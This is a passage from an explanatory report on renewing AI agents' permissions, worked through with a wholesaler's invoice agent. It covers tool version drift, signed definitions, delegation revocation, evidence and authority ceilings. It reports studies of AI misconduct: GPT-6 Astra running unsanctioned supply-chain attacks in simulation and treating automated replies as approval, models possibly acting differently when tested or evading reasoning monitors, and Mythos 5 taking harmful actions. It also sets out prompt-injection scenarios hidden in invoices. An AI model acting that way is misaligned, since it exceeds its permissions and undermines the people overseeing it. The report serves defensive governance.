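A code change can also alter what an existing function does. Kim and Kang sent two versions of GitHub's MCP server a request to create a code repository, specifying only its name. Version 1.4 requested a private repository, and version 1.3 requested a public one. If a company went back to version 1.3 while such a request was waiting for approval, the agent could publish code that the approver expected to stay private. A function's behavior may also change if a software library the tool depends on is updated, or if the tool's name starts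 pointing to a different provider's machine.

An agent can gain access to new information even if its tools and code stay the same. For example, the personnel department might start storing salary files in a folder that the agent can already read. A new connection can have a similar effect. In another of Kim and Kang's tests, a model asked the agent software OpenClaw for a list of tasks while its session was empty. After a reconnection, the same request went to another session and returned a task from there in all three runs.

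Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often MCP servers change in the protocol's public registry, which listed 21,643 of them in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1 percent had changed their description, software packages or network addresses. In 40.6 percent, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Many of these changes were probably harmless, since a reworded description counts as one. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2 percent) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan assumes that most of them were routine migrations, but users can't tell a migration from a takeover using the registry.

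These figures cover a young registry of mostly obscure servers, so the rate may differ for the tools a large company uses. They also leave out changes in the tools, because the registry does not store tool definitions. A company that wants to compare today's definition with the approved one has to keep its own copy of the approved version.

### Signed and versioned definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP that would make such comparisons routine. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The process has four steps:

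1. The provider writes a definition that includes the tool's version number and the permissions it needs, then signs it.
2. The agent's software checks the signature before it offers the tool to the user or the model.
3. When the user approves the tool, the software stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
4. When the software sees the tool again, it compares the new definition with the stored record.

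A newer version triggers a new request for approval. So does a definition with the same version number but a different hash, which may indicate tampering. For a version older than the approved one, the company's policy determines whether to allow it, warn the user or block it. The GitHub example shows why a company should not allow older versions automatically.

At renewal, a reviewer can use the same record to see whether a tool differs from the one the company approved, and compare the two definitions to see what changed. Bhatt and colleagues have published code to show that the extension is feasible, but the extension helps only if both tool providers and the makers of agent software adopt it.

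### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature proves that someone with the provider's key signed this definition and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the tool's code does what the definition describes. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a user approves version 1.0 of a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which may use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, the provider changes the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them, but still labels the tool version 1.0. If the provider doesn't change the signed definition, the signature and hash checks will still pass.

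ETDI has further protections against this. It requires a new version for every change in functionality, and the tool's definition can include a hash of the formal description of the service behind the tool. But a dishonest provider can ignore the requirement, and the code can change while that description stays the same. A stronger protection is for the agent's software to limit each tool to its declared permissions, which might block the search for documents even though the signature is valid.

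An honest provider's tool can also change while its definition stays the same. Kim and Kang found that version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database tool, altered a database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 refused the same request. The part of the definition that described this function was the same in both versions. A company that had approved version 0.22.2 and frozen the tool there would have kept the fault.

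Freezing versions also interrupts work. Kim and Kang compared several policies on six requests that were waiting when a tool's version changed. Under the replacement version, three would still have had a private effect and three would have made something public. Insisting on the original version stopped all six, and approving the whole replacement version let all six through. Kim and Kang's system uses the tool's source code to predict what each request would do, and it allowed only the three whose effects would have stayed private. The test was small, and the method requires access to the source code and an expert to describe which parts of it matter.

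In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that signed definitions help people decide what to allow, but the services behind the tools still have to enforce the limits. They suggest "effect contracts", which would list the data a tool can access and send, who receives it, and what the tool can change. If a tool began forwarding data to an outside service, its contract would have to change even if its name and inputs did not. The company would then check whether the existing grant covered the new disclosure. Keeping these contracts accurate is still a research problem, particularly for services whose code outsiders cannot inspect.

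### Tools that become dangerous together

Two tools can create a new danger when an agent has both, even if neither tool has changed. An agent that can read private files but has no way to send anything out can't leak them to an outsider until it gains a messaging tool. A reviewer who examined each tool separately might reasonably approve both.

The risk is greatest when the agent also reads text from strangers, because that text may contain instructions to send the private files somewhere. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog discusses labels that would mark which tools read private data, which take in untrusted content and which can send data out. The agent's software could then prevent any single run from combining all three. Several proposals to define such labels were still open at the time. In the meantime, a company can label its own tools by hand, which is safer than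 relying on labels from a provider it does not trust.

### Effective access

An agent's effective access is everything it can reach, whether directly, through shared credentials or through other agents. This can be much wider than the access it was granted.

Shared credentials are easy to overlook because they belong to the tools. Suppose an email tool and a scheduling tool log in with the same company account. When somebody lets that account read calendars for the scheduling tool, the email tool may gain the same access. An agent can also gain access through other agents. An agent that cannot open contracts can still learn what they contain if it can ask the legal department's agent to summarise them.

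An agent can also have more access than the user granted, because a scope such as `email.send` does not name a recipient. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send a summary only to Alice, but the mail service receives a general credential for sending mail, so it will also deliver a message to Bob.

### Sub-agents at renewal

A sub-agent is an agent that does part of another agent's work. Suppose the invoice agent has a sub-agent turn scanned invoices into text and lets it open the invoice folder. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, requires that a sub-agent's permissions, the resources they cover, its budget and its end date all stay within those of its parent, here the invoice agent. If the sub-agent needs more, someone with independent authority has to grant it.

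These limits determine what should happen on day 90:

- **If the company renews the parent's grant,** the sub-agent's old access still ends with the old grant. The invoice agent may delegate access again, but only after someone has checked the sub-agent's need and tools too.
- **If the company narrows the grant,** the sub-agent loses whatever its parent loses. If the invoice agent may now read only this year's invoices, the sub-agent can't go on opening older ones.
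- **If the company refuses renewal,** the sub-agent loses everything it held through the invoice agent.

Refusing to renew an agent's permissions is more complicated when its sub-agent has a second parent. Suppose the sales team's agent uses the same sub-agent to read customers' orders. If the company refuses to renew the invoice agent's permissions, the sub-agent should lose access to the invoice folder but keep access to the orders. It should also keep access to the company's text-recognition service if both parents had given it that permission.

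Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, express this as a rule. For each permission, let *G* be the network of delegations, *e* the delegation that someone has withdrawn, and reach(*G*) the set of agents that an unbroken chain of delegations connects to an original source of authority, such as the company. The agents that should lose the permission are those in

reach(*G*) but not in reach(*G* without *e*)

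The researchers tested their rule on workflows they had designed, withdrawing 320 delegations from agents that had another valid parent. Their rule kept all 320 agents working, while a rule that cut off everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped them all. This difference follows from how the two rules are defined, so the tests mainly show that the software applies the rules correctly.

When several grants expire on the same day, the effects of refusing them should be calculated together, as Liu and colleagues do. If the company refuses both the invoice agent and the sales agent, and checks each refusal against the old records, it will find each time that the sub-agent still has another parent. The sub-agent would then keep its access with no valid parent. Liu and colleagues' rule assumes that one valid parent is enough. If the company requires both departments to approve the sub-agent's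 access, the sub-agent should lose that access when either department withdraws its approval.

When a sub-agent continues working for only one of its parents, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, require an explicit switch to that parent's authority, so that the sub-agent doesn't do the sales team's work with the invoice agent's permissions. They also warn that queued work can still run after permission is refused. In their small test suite, a previously scheduled action still went through in three runs where the controller had only cancelled the task or retired its authority. It failed in both runs where the receiving service had also begun to block the old authority.

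### Microsoft's advice on binding tools to identities

In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends that each agent have its own identity, with a named owner, a stated purpose and a preconfigured list of approved tools. The identity should stay the same, but extra permissions should last only as long as the work that requires them. Each service should check the agent's permissions on every call instead of assuming that an earlier program has done so.

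Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions that nobody approved as a whole. Microsoft therefore advises companies to analyse permissions in combination and to require a new approval when a workflow changes materially, though it does not define a material change.

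This recommendation comes from Microsoft, which sells identity products, and the guidance includes no measurements of how well the approach works. Giving each agent its own identity still makes it easier to find out who did what and to shut off one agent without stopping others. The approved list helps guard against new tools, but it will miss a function added to an existing tool unless it records versions and definitions as well as names.

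### The invoice agent's email tool

Vos can check the invoice agent's tools in four steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call, with its provider, version, server address and definition.
2. Compare this list with the one the company approved, and treat any added function as a new request.
3. Trace what each tool can reach, including through the account it logs in with and any other agents it can call.
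4. Mark which tools read private data, which take in text from outsiders and which can send data out, then look for dangerous combinations.

The approval form lists permissions but not tool versions, so the IT team reconstructs the original versions from its installation records.

| Tool | Day 0 | Day 90 | What Vos should find out |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Invoice reader | 3.1 | 3.1 | Whether the folder holds new kinds of document |
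| Purchase-order reader | 2.4 | 2.4 | Whether the order system holds new kinds of data |
| Payment tool | 5.0 | 5.1 | Whether it still enforces the 5,000-euro limit |
| Supplier-record editor | 1.8 | 1.8 | Whether the agent still needs it at all |
| Email tool | 2.1 | 2.6 | What its new contact search can reach |

On day 0, the email tool could only send messages to addresses the agent supplied. Its new definition adds a contact search. The tool logs in with an account that can read the whole company address book, so the agent can now look up every employee's job title and mobile number, as well as the company's customers. The permission is still called "send email outside the company". If the provider had added the search without changing the definition, Vos could have found it only by checking what the account can read or by testing the tool.

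The fourth step shows that the agent has had all three parts of the dangerous combination since day 0, because it reads invoices written by outsiders, can see private purchase orders and can email anyone. The address book makes this worse, because a fraudster could hide text in an invoice telling the agent to send the names and numbers of everyone who releases payments. Those details would help the fraudster impersonate them.

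Vos should not renew the address-book access as though the company had already approved it. Matching invoices doesn't require it, so he should ask the IT team to give the email tool its own account that cannot read the address book. Going back to version 2.1 would also remove the address-book search, but the team would first have to check whether later versions fixed any security flaws.

Even if the agent is allowed to email only the supplier whose invoice doesn't match, a dishonest supplier could hide instructions in the invoice and receive the agent's reply. So the company should also limit what the agent can write, for example to a fixed template with the invoice number, the order number and the difference between the two amounts.

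## Whether the risk has changed

Even if Henrik Vos finds that the invoice agent needs a permission, that its model and tools pass his checks, and that someone is responsible for it, the permission could still be too dangerous to renew. The risk depends on what could go wrong, how likely that is, how bad it would be, and how far the company could reverse it.

Mistakes of the same size can differ greatly in how easily they can be undone. If the agent drafts a payment of 4,000 euros to the wrong account, a colleague can delete the draft. But once the agent releases the payment, the company depends on the bank to recover the money before the recipient withdraws it.

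The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US recommend a similar analysis in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to have a person approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with letting one release payments by itself.

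According to the guidance, an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". This describes well how much damage an agent could do, but the likelihood of damage also depends on the model, the attackers and the safeguards around the agent. The guidance illustrates its advice with invented scenarios and includes no measurements, so Vos can't use it to calculate how much risk a particular permission adds.

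### How risk changes around an unchanged agent

Suppose a haulage company lets an agent read its route plans to answer questions from staff. On day 0, a leak of the plans would be embarrassing. On day 50, the company starts carrying expensive medicines, and a thief could use leaked plans to find them. A leak would now do much more harm, even though the agent, its task, its owner and its tools have not changed.

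Risk can also rise because a safeguard disappears. For example, the wholesaler's bank might have held payments overnight but now send them within seconds. The invoice agent makes no more mistakes than before, but finance staff no longer have a night to cancel a mistaken payment. Risk can also fall, such as when the bank starts checking that the name on an account matches the supplier's.

Attackers may also become more capable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2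 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments and, Engadget reports, to treat any analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

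A company that approved a 90-day grant in mid-September would have heard this news shortly before renewal. Suppose the approver had accepted the risk of a stolen credential because a thief would first have to break into the company's network, which seemed difficult and expensive. The approver should reconsider that estimate even if nobody has changed the agent.

### Valid evidence and applicable evidence

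An old test result can be perfectly sound and still say little about today's risk. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates two questions about such evidence. Evidence is valid if it is still sound in itself, and applicable if the conditions it assumed still hold. A piece of evidence *e* can support an agent's authority at time *t* only if

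Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*<sub>*t*</sub>)

are both true, where *X*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of the agent and its surroundings at that time.

Suppose a company tests a trading agent in calm markets and, because it does well, lets it trade without supervision. Then prices begin to swing violently. The tests are still valid, since nobody has found a mistake in them, but they assumed calm markets and no longer apply. In Shajari's design, the system could respond by lowering the agent's trading limits, requiring human approval for each trade, or letting the agent only recommend trades. It needs to show only that the remaining evidence no longer justifies so much freedom, not that the agent has become unsafe. New evidence can restore the agent's authority, but never above the ceiling.

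The system numbers each version of the agent's authority so that it can recognise decisions made under an earlier one. In Shajari's example, an order passes through these steps:

1. The system authorises the order under version 41 and puts it in a queue.
2. New evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42.
3. A program takes the order from the queue and tries to send it to the broker.
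4. A checkpoint finds that the order belongs to version 41 and rejects it.
5. If the company allows the order to be reconsidered, it must pass a complete new authorization under version 42.

Suppose the limit falls from 1,000 shares to 200 while two orders are queued, one for 500 shares and one for 150. The checkpoint rejects both. The 500-share order would fail under the new limit anyway, but the 150-share order could pass when the system checks it again.

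Nobody edited the company's policy between the two versions. The policy might always have allowed the agent to trade 1,000 shares with applicable evidence of its reliability and 200 without it. A system that rechecked orders only after a policy edit would have sent the order for 500 shares. The version number stays the same if new evidence leaves the agent's authority unchanged, so queued orders don't have to start again after every minor change in the market.

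Shajari, the paper's author, tested the design in a single trading setting with a simulated broker. The tests covered how the system rejects outdated orders and how it tightens and restores the agent's authority. Shajari presents them as evidence about this implementation in one field, and does not claim that the design would prevent harm elsewhere. The system also has to detect that conditions have changed. If it receives no data on market swings, version 41 stays current and the order goes through.

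A reviewer can use the same distinction without building such a system, as long as someone recorded the assumptions behind each test. If the record contains only "passed, 50 out of 50", Vos can check whether someone scored the test correctly, but not whether its conditions resemble the agent's work today.

### What a clean record proves

The evidence most readily available at renewal is usually the agent's own record. As with the 50 test invoices, how much it proves depends partly on how many tasks it covers. If an agent makes a serious mistake in a fraction *q* of its tasks, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without one is

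(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The invoice agent's new model released nine payments in its first 30 days. Even if all nine were correct, they would not rule out a fairly high error rate, because a model that got 28 percent of payments wrong would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all nine right. If the new model also drafted 300 payments without a mistake, a model with a drafting error rate of 1 percent would have about the same chance of matching that record.

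This calculation concerns reliability, which is how often the agent does ordinary work correctly, and it assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. It does not cover resistance to attack, which is whether the agent still acts correctly when somebody is trying to make it fail. An attacker has no reason to send typical tasks. Suppose an agent mishandles one wording in 10,000. If wordings arrive at random, the agent is 99.99 percent reliable, but a fraudster who discovers that wording can use it every time.

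A clean record is weak evidence that the agent can resist attacks if nobody has attacked it, and stronger evidence if people have. If the wholesaler received a fraudulent invoice every week and the agent held back all of them, Vos would have some evidence that it resists those kinds of fraud. He would still need to know about attempts that the agent failed to recognise, which are the most likely to be missing from its log.

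Evidence that the agent produces itself cannot settle whether it resists attack. A report helps distinguish a sound agent from a compromised one only if the two would probably report different things. An attacker who can make the agent send money to the wrong account may also be able to make it write "supplier confirmed the new details", which is what a sound agent would write after a genuine confirmation. The agent's account of its work can still help finance staff find ordinary mistakes, because they can compare it with the invoices.

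The Five Eyes agencies describe a procurement agent whose company gave it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluated those permissions only at deployment. An attacker gains control of a minor tool that the agent uses and can then alter contracts and approve payments. In the logs, a trusted agent appears to be doing its job, which delays discovery. The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs, and preventing agents from writing to those logs.

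An outside test doesn't rely on the agent's own account, but the agent may behave differently when it recognises the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Testers can also try only the attacks that people have thought of so far, so passing a test is good evidence about known attacks but weaker evidence about new ones.

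### A new model under the same permissions

An agent's risk may change when its model changes, even if the company decides it is still the same agent. On 28 September 2026 AISI announced that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on outside software more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. A company that replaced Sol with Astra on the basis of Sol's results would have relied on evidence that was valid for Sol but not for Astra.

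AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra on simulated cyber-security tasks. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the researchers generally used the model's highest reasoning setting and turned off its cyber safeguards. Those safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. In some scenarios, the researchers gave the model a summary of earlier work to reproduce a long task without running it in full. According to Help Net Security, AISI sees the main limitation as the possibility that the model noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

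Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company whose agent can request approval should therefore make sure that the agent cannot treat an automatic reply as approval.

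Vos cannot tell from the percentages how often either model would misuse a payment permission, because paying invoices is a different task and the public version of Astra has the safeguards that AISI turned off. OpenAI also reports that in its evaluations Astra, the newer model, was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, although Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. These findings are compatible, because a model can break fewer rules in general and still be worse in one kind of situation.

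Replacing a model can also reduce a specific risk. Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated version of a situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates Anthropic calls concerning. They did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real work.

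Two models may reach the same good result for different reasons. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) compares the reasons models gave for not completing an unsanctioned attack in simulation. Some reasons were that the attack would be harmful or outside the scope of the task, and others were that it was impractical. The researchers warn that the reasons were often mixed and hard to interpret. If a model stopped only because of a practical obstacle, it may no longer hold back if a renewal gives it a more capable tool.

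### The invoice agent after an attempted fraud

On day 82, the wholesaler receives an email, apparently from a packaging supplier, asking it to pay future invoices into a new bank account. The email quotes the number and amount of an open invoice. A clerk calls the supplier on the number in the company's files and learns that the supplier did not write it. The company loses no money. The agent never saw the email, so its record is unaffected.

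Vos should not treat every scam as a reason to restrict the agent. Fraudsters send general requests for payment to thousands of companies, and he would learn very little from receiving another. But whoever wrote this email knew about an open invoice, and may have been reading messages in the supplier's or the wholesaler's mailbox. The clerk's success is evidence that telephoning works, but not of how the agent would have handled the request.

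The attempt also casts doubt on some of the agent's earlier work. During the records project, it sent 31 emails asking suppliers to confirm their account numbers. Even a reply sent from a supplier's address supports an account number only if the supplier, and not a fraudster, controlled the mailbox at the time. Clerks entered a few corrections during the project, so Vos should have someone telephone those suppliers before the company pays them again.

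He can then consider what the agent could do under each permission if a fraudster deceived it:

| Permission | What could go wrong | Could the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and purchase orders | The agent follows hidden instructions or picks up private details that another tool can send out | Not after the details have left the company |
| Draft payments | A draft names the fraudster's account | Yes, if someone checks the account before release |
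| Release payments up to 5,000 euros | The agent pays the fraudster, perhaps more than once | Only if the bank can recover the money |
| Edit supplier bank details | Later payments to that supplier go to the fraudster | The record is easy to correct, but the payments may be lost |
| Send email outside the company | The agent reveals details that help with another fraud | No |

The permission to edit bank details can lead to losses above the agent's 5,000-euro payment limit, which applies only to money the agent releases itself. If the agent changes a supplier's account number, a member of the finance team may later release 40,000 euros to the new account, believing the record is correct.

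The attempt also makes this permission more valuable to check. In the earlier invented calculation, a check was worth 8 euros when the facts had probably not changed. If Vos now thinks fraud is ten times as likely, the same check is worth 80 euros, twice its cost. So an event that didn't involve the agent can change which checks are worthwhile.

Vos has already found that the agent no longer needs to edit bank details. Even if the records project had overrun and the agent had still needed the permission, he should have refused to renew it after the attempted fraud. Clerks could have entered the few remaining corrections after telephoning the suppliers. This would have taken longer, but the agent could not have acted on a forged request.

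The results of the test invoices can still help the finance director decide whether to renew the agent's permission to release payments. But the fraudster's recent email quoted a real open invoice, and the test covers that method only if one of its suspicious requests did the same. Someone who does not depend on the agent should add several versions of the email to the test and rerun it. If the agent accepts any of them, the finance director should withhold the permission.

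If the agent rejects them all, the finance director will know only that it resists those versions, so the company will still need a safeguard that works when the agent is wrong. The payment system could refuse to pay any account number that a person has not confirmed by telephone. Whoever reads the Friday list of released payments should also compare it with the bank's statement, since a deceived agent could produce a list that looks correct.

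Vos should record these safeguards on the new form, next to the permissions that depend on them. The next reviewer can then see which permissions to reconsider if the bank changes its procedures or the clerks stop phoning suppliers.

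## Whether renewal should narrow authority

Henrik Vos now has good reason to drop one of the invoice agent's permissions, doubts about two more, and no serious doubts about the other three. He could decide each case on its merits, but the wholesaler will have other agents to renew, often with less information, so it needs a rule for permissions that nobody has argued for or against.

### Three versions of the rule

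A new grant is narrower than the old one if it allows nothing new and leaves out something the old grant allowed. "Renewal should narrow authority" can mean any of three rules:

- Mandatory narrowing: every renewal must produce a narrower grant.
- Narrowing by default: the new grant keeps an old permission only if somebody records why the coming term's work requires it in that form.
- Optional narrowing: the reviewer may remove permissions, and any that nobody removes continue.

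Mandatory narrowing cannot be the right rule for every agent, because some agents already have only the permissions they need. Suppose a bakery's agent has two permissions, one to read the day's orders from a folder and one to write the totals into a spreadsheet. It needs both, so taking either away at renewal would break it. The bakery could shorten the term instead, but if it halved a 90-day term at every renewal, the agent would have less than a day after seven renewals. Mandatory narrowing also encourages people to request spare permissions at the start so that they have something to give up later.

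Making narrowing optional gives the right result at the bakery, but it also allows any renewal that just copies the old permissions. If Vos were busy and signed the old list, the invoice agent would keep editing bank details, and nobody would have broken the rule.

Under narrowing by default, the bakery's reviewer writes one sentence to justify each of the two permissions, and both continue. At the wholesaler, nobody can honestly justify the permission to edit bank details, so it ends. Optional narrowing would lead to the same results if a careful reviewer considered every permission. But a permission that nobody reviews continues under optional narrowing, whereas it ends under narrowing by default.

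The main argument for narrowing an agent's authority at renewal is that people notice a missing permission much sooner than an unnecessary one. If the company drops a permission the agent needs, the agent's next request fails and somebody can find out why, whereas an unnecessary permission causes no failure until somebody misuses it. Emergency permissions are an exception, since the first failed request may come during the emergency. A company should list those separately and decide explicitly whether to renew each one.

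A useful reason for renewing a permission names the work that needs it and the date or event that will end that work, so the next reviewer has something to check. A recorded reason such as "still required" is worthless because a reviewer could paste it next to all six permissions.

Research is little help in choosing between these defaults. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state, found that only 72 dealt with authority. The case for narrowing by default therefore rests more on the argument about mistakes than on measured results.

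### The ceiling and the theorem

In Zhang and Zhang's account, each grant has a transition envelope, which determines whether the grant survives changes to the agent, and a ceiling, *B*. The ceiling is the set of all effects, such as a payment from a particular account, that the agent may ever have under the grant. The grant also sets a starting level of authority within *B*.

While the grant runs, software can propose a different level. A monitor outside the agent's control then computes the active authority:

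*P* = *P*<sub>proposed</sub> ∩ *B*

The symbol ∩ means keeping only what is in both sets. Suppose the invoice agent's ceiling is 5,000 euros per payment, but the company starts it with a limit of 500. If the software proposes 2,000 and the monitor accepts the evidence for it, the limit becomes 2,000. If the software proposes 8,000, the limit still can't rise above 5,000.

Lowering the active authority needs no justification, but raising it requires the kind of evidence the grant specifies, such as a series of correct test payments. Evidence cannot raise the ceiling, *B*, which only a new grant from the user can replace.

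Zhang and Zhang prove that under this arrangement every protected effect (every effect the monitor is supposed to control) falls within a ceiling that the user issued, however much the agent changes. They call this non-amplification. It depends on four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
2. An action never does more than the monitor has verified that it requests.
3. All active authority, including any the agent delegates, lies within a ceiling the user issued.
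4. The agent cannot alter the monitor.

The proof is short. Let Eff(*a*) be the effects that an action *a* actually has, and Req(*a*) the effects that the monitor has verified as requested. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". For every action the monitor admits,

Eff(*a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

The first step is assumption 2. The second is the monitor's check, which allows an action only if the active authority covers the request. The third is assumption 3, which holds for the agent itself because of the formula for *P*. The chain covers every protected effect because each one passes through the monitor and the agent cannot tamper with the check.

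Assumption 2 is the hardest to ensure. In one of Zhang and Zhang's constructed examples, a coding agent may run local tests but has no network access. Someone adds a network service without notifying the monitor, and the agent configures the test program to send its output there. The monitor receives a request to run a local test and allows it, and the data leaves the company. The wholesaler's email tool has a similar problem, because a monitor that checked only the name of its permission would have missed the new contact search.

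The theorem also does not show that the ceiling is sensible. If the agent pays a fraudster 4,900 euros, the payment is under the ceiling and the theorem still holds.

### Why copying the ceiling is a decision

When the wholesaler's grant expires on day 90, its ceiling expires too. The renewal is a new grant and needs its own ceiling. If Vos signs the old list, he chooses *B* again and allows the agent to redirect any supplier's payments for another 90 days. He has to make that choice himself, however good the agent's record is. Under Zhang and Zhang's model, a good record could justify more authority beneath the old ceiling, but it could not extend the ceiling.

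Zhang and Zhang explain why renewing a generous ceiling while keeping the active authority low protects a company less than it seems to. Evidence of good work accumulates, and the software can easily keep proposing whatever authority it last justified, so the active authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. They suggest a decay rule that drops any authority the agent has not used within a set number of steps. This reduces everyday exposure, but the agent can earn the authority back the same way as before.

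If the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to produce it too. The company should then judge the grant as though the agent already had the maximum authority it allows. To guarantee a lower limit, the company has to require something the agent cannot produce during its work, such as an independent evaluation or a human signature.

The theorem requires each effect to fall within at least one ceiling that the user issued, so if two grants overlap, an effect needs to fit only one of them. If Vos issues a smaller grant on day 80 but forgets to revoke the old one, the agent can use the larger ceiling until day 90.

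Zhang and Zhang have no general method for choosing a ceiling, which has to be low enough to give a strong guarantee but high enough to let useful work continue. The old list can still be a starting point if it does not override current policy. *AgentBetta* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts its configuration, including its permissions, to the task. The agent may use its history to choose a starting configuration, but an outside limit prevents that history from restoring more access than current policy allows. The evaluation does not show how much this contributes to security, because the same enforcement layer blocked prohibited actions for every agent compared.

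### Changes that are neither wider nor narrower

Suppose the wholesaler replaces its order system, and the agent needs to read the new one instead of the old one. The old and new grants each allow something the other does not, so neither is narrower than the other. The new system might also hold customers' credit records, which the original approver never considered. On a form, the exchange would still look like no change, because the agent has six permissions before and after.

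Counting permissions doesn't show whether renewal has narrowed an agent's authority. An agent could give up 40 folders of product photographs, gain one folder of salaries, and end up with fewer permissions but more dangerous access.

For this reason Zhang and Zhang treat an incomparable proposal like an increase, so it needs evidence even beneath the ceiling. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply a similar rule to individual tool calls. In their system, a policy states which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when

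*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The system applies a narrowing automatically, but treats any other change as an expansion that needs approval. An informal passage in the paper calls a policy an expansion only if it allows a strictly larger set of calls, which would exclude a policy that adds some calls and removes others. A developer should follow the formal definition, under which a single new call makes the change an expansion.

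Their main example shows both kinds of change. A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email, and the email asks for a summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Adding the Slack tool expands the agent's permissions, so it needs approval. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice, the system narrows the permission to messages sent to that name, without asking anyone. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, only 6 percent of policy changes needed approval. These were short tasks, so the share could be quite different at a quarterly renewal.

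When a renewal request proposes swapping access to the old order system for access to the new one, the company can handle the two changes separately. It can remove the old access immediately and treat the new access as a fresh request that needs approval from the new system's owner. Otherwise, people could obtain almost any access by offering to give up access they no longer wanted.

Software can help compare the old and new permissions, because two policies may list the same actions but grant different access. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* compares two policies that both let a user start and stop servers. The old one covers only servers tagged with the user's name, and the new one omits that condition. The check reports a failure because the new policy could grant more access. A company can also compare a proposed policy with a reference policy that sets the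 maximum access allowed, which is close to a written ceiling.

Checking each limit separately can miss a change, as *SchemaCaps* (2026) points out in its study of tool updates. Suppose the payment tool requires an invoice number or an order number, and a new version requires neither. A field-by-field comparison shows no change, because each number was already optional if the other was present. But the agent can now make a payment with no reference. *SchemaCaps* therefore compares the permitted combinations of fields, and calls for a decision when its software cannot tell whether the update adds any.

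### Ways to narrow a permission

A reviewer often doesn't need to remove a permission, because they can limit it in several ways. Each limit leaves a gap that another may have to close.

| What the reviewer limits | Example for the invoice agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | It may draft payments but not release them | A person may release a bad draft without reading it |
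| Resources | It may read supplier invoices but not employees' expense claims | Someone may save a sensitive file in the permitted folder |
| Amounts | It may release up to 1,000 euros per payment | It may make many payments, unless there is also a total |
| Recipients | It may pay only accounts that a person has confirmed | The confirmation may be wrong or out of date |
| Duration | It may release payments for 30 days | It has the full permission on each of those days |
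| Human countersignature | A colleague must approve each payment to a new supplier | The colleague may approve everything |

Limits on resources and recipients require rules about the details of each request. Yu and colleagues' experimental software checked only the names of capabilities, so an agent with permission to send a message could have sent the wrong content without breaking any rule. *Progent*'s policies can restrict a tool's inputs, for example to one recipient or a maximum sum.

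On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues used *Progent* to reduce the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent while maintaining the agent's success at ordinary tasks. They assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. The policy written at the start of each task, with no later updates, reduced the rate to 2.5 percent, so most of the protection in these tests came from starting with narrow permissions. But no policy of this kind can stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires, such as a dishonest seller persuading a shopping agent to prefer his product.

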